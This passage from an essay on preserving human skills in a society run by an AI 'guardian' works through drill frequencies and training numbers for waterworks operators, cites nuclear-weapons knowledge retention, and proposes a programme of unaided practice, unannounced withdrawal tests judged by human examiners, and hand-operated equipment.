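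In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly. Thompson (2007) went back to original records from American wartime shipbuilding, the best-known case, and found much less forgetting, possibly none. That makes rapid loss in a working factory doubtful, but it is weaker evidence about a skill that a whole society stops using, because the shipyards were still building ships.

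Most civil skills are easier to preserve than bomb design, since people teach them openly and many work in each trade. The lesson from Fogbank is that the guardian should have people practise in complete teams, with older and younger members together, before the older ones retire. People who have each passed an individual course may still not know who does what in an emergency.

### How many people to train

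The amount of training depends on how quickly people forget and how often they practise. Suppose a country needs at least 1,000 people who can run its waterworks by hand at any moment. Everyone is competent right after a drill, and 80% still are six months later. If the loss is exponential, then:

share still competent = 0.8^(months since the drill ÷ 6)

people to train = 1,000 ÷ share still competent just before the next drill

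With a drill every six months, the country has to train 1,000 ÷ 0.8, or 1,250 people. After two years without a drill, the share of trainees who still have the skill is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the country has to train about 2,440.

| Time between drills | Competent just before the next drill | People to train | Places at drills per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 80% | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 1 year | 64% | about 1,560 | about 1,560 |
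| 2 years | 41% | about 2,440 | about 1,220 |

Drilling every two years needs only half as many places a year, but it requires first training for about 1,190 more people. If that training takes three years each, training the extra people would take about 3,570 person-years. Also, just before a drill, more than half of the two-yearly group could not do the job, and nobody would know which ones.

The figures are based on everyone drilling on the same day. If the drills were spread evenly over time, some people would always have practised recently, so the country would need only about 1,120 people with six-monthly drills or 1,510 with two-yearly ones. It would still have to ensure that each waterworks had enough recently trained people.

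Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low:

- Forgetting usually slows down with time, and repeated practice slows it further. Both would reduce the number needed with two-yearly drills.
- The calculation assumes nobody leaves. If 10% of the trained people retired or moved away each year, and replacements had to wait for the next drill, the two-yearly figure would rise to about 3,010.
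- The 80% is invented, and may be optimistic for a demanding skill. Even monthly practice left many people in the resuscitation trial short of its strict standard.
- People may have to work in teams. If a plant needs five particular people and all of them must be competent, the chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%, six months after a drill, but only about 1% after two years.

The team calculation also assumes that people forget independently of each other. If the drill left out an important step, everyone might miss it, and training more people the same way would not help.

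### A workable programme

The closest thing to a legal model again comes from the nuclear field. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program*, first passed in 2015, requires the government to "continually exercise" every capability needed to design, make and deploy nuclear weapons. It also requires staff to pass knowledge and direct experience to the next generation, and calls for periodic demonstrations with prototypes and flight tests. Scheber complained of atrophied skills ten years after the law passed, so a legal duty may not be enough without real work to practise on.

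A guardian's programme would need six parts. Some have direct evidence behind them, but nobody has tested them together.

| Part | What supports it | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Named skills, each with a minimum standard | Resuscitation training, where a clear standard lets trainers measure decline | That anyone can list every skill a society would need |
| Protected unaided practice | Trials of refresher practice, and removal tests that found harm from full answers | How much practice most civil jobs need |
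| System-regulated help | The chess trial, in which players without a help button learned more | That it works for decades, or for people who don't want the skill |
| Unannounced withdrawal tests | Short experiments that removed a chatbot without warning | That a town or a country could do this safely |
| Human teachers who train successors | The delays when the Soviet Union and the NNSA had to recreate practical knowledge | That teachers who have never faced a real failure can pass on good judgement |
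| Equipment simple enough to run by hand | The sextant, a much less accurate fallback that still works | That a large population could live on such equipment |

The skills people need are easiest to name for work with a visible result, such as supplying clean water, and much harder to name for governing. A mayor whose city has just lost its guardian has to decide who gets electricity first and persuade everyone else to accept it. None of the trials of AI tutors measured anything like that. Elected councils could keep making some real decisions without AI advice, but we can only guess whether this would prepare them for a crisis.

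Withdrawal tests would have to start small. The guardian might hand over one waterworks for an hour, then for a day, and later include the power station that supplies it. People should not know the date, because advance notice would make them seem readier than they usually are. They should not be able to end the test just by waiting, although the guardian would have to step in if someone was in danger. Human examiners should judge the results, because a fault in the guardian's judgement could hide the weakness the tests were meant to find.

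Training successors takes a long time even when the organisation is working well. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a three-year course in which 10 to 15 of its scientists spend up to 20 hours a week studying nuclear-weapons science. A guardian could write the lessons for such a course and tutor the students, but people would have to do some of the teaching to be able to continue without the guardian. Each group of teachers should therefore train the next while experienced colleagues can still correct them.

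Operators can't practise taking over a plant that has no manual controls, so the equipment has to be ready before this training can work. A simpler substitute may not be ready when someone needs it. As a precaution, the NNSA planned to develop a material that was easier to make than Fogbank, but GAO found that it failed to carry out the plan effectively. A guardian would do better to build hand-operated valves, pumps and switches into each system from the start, and to have people use them often enough to notice when one stops working.
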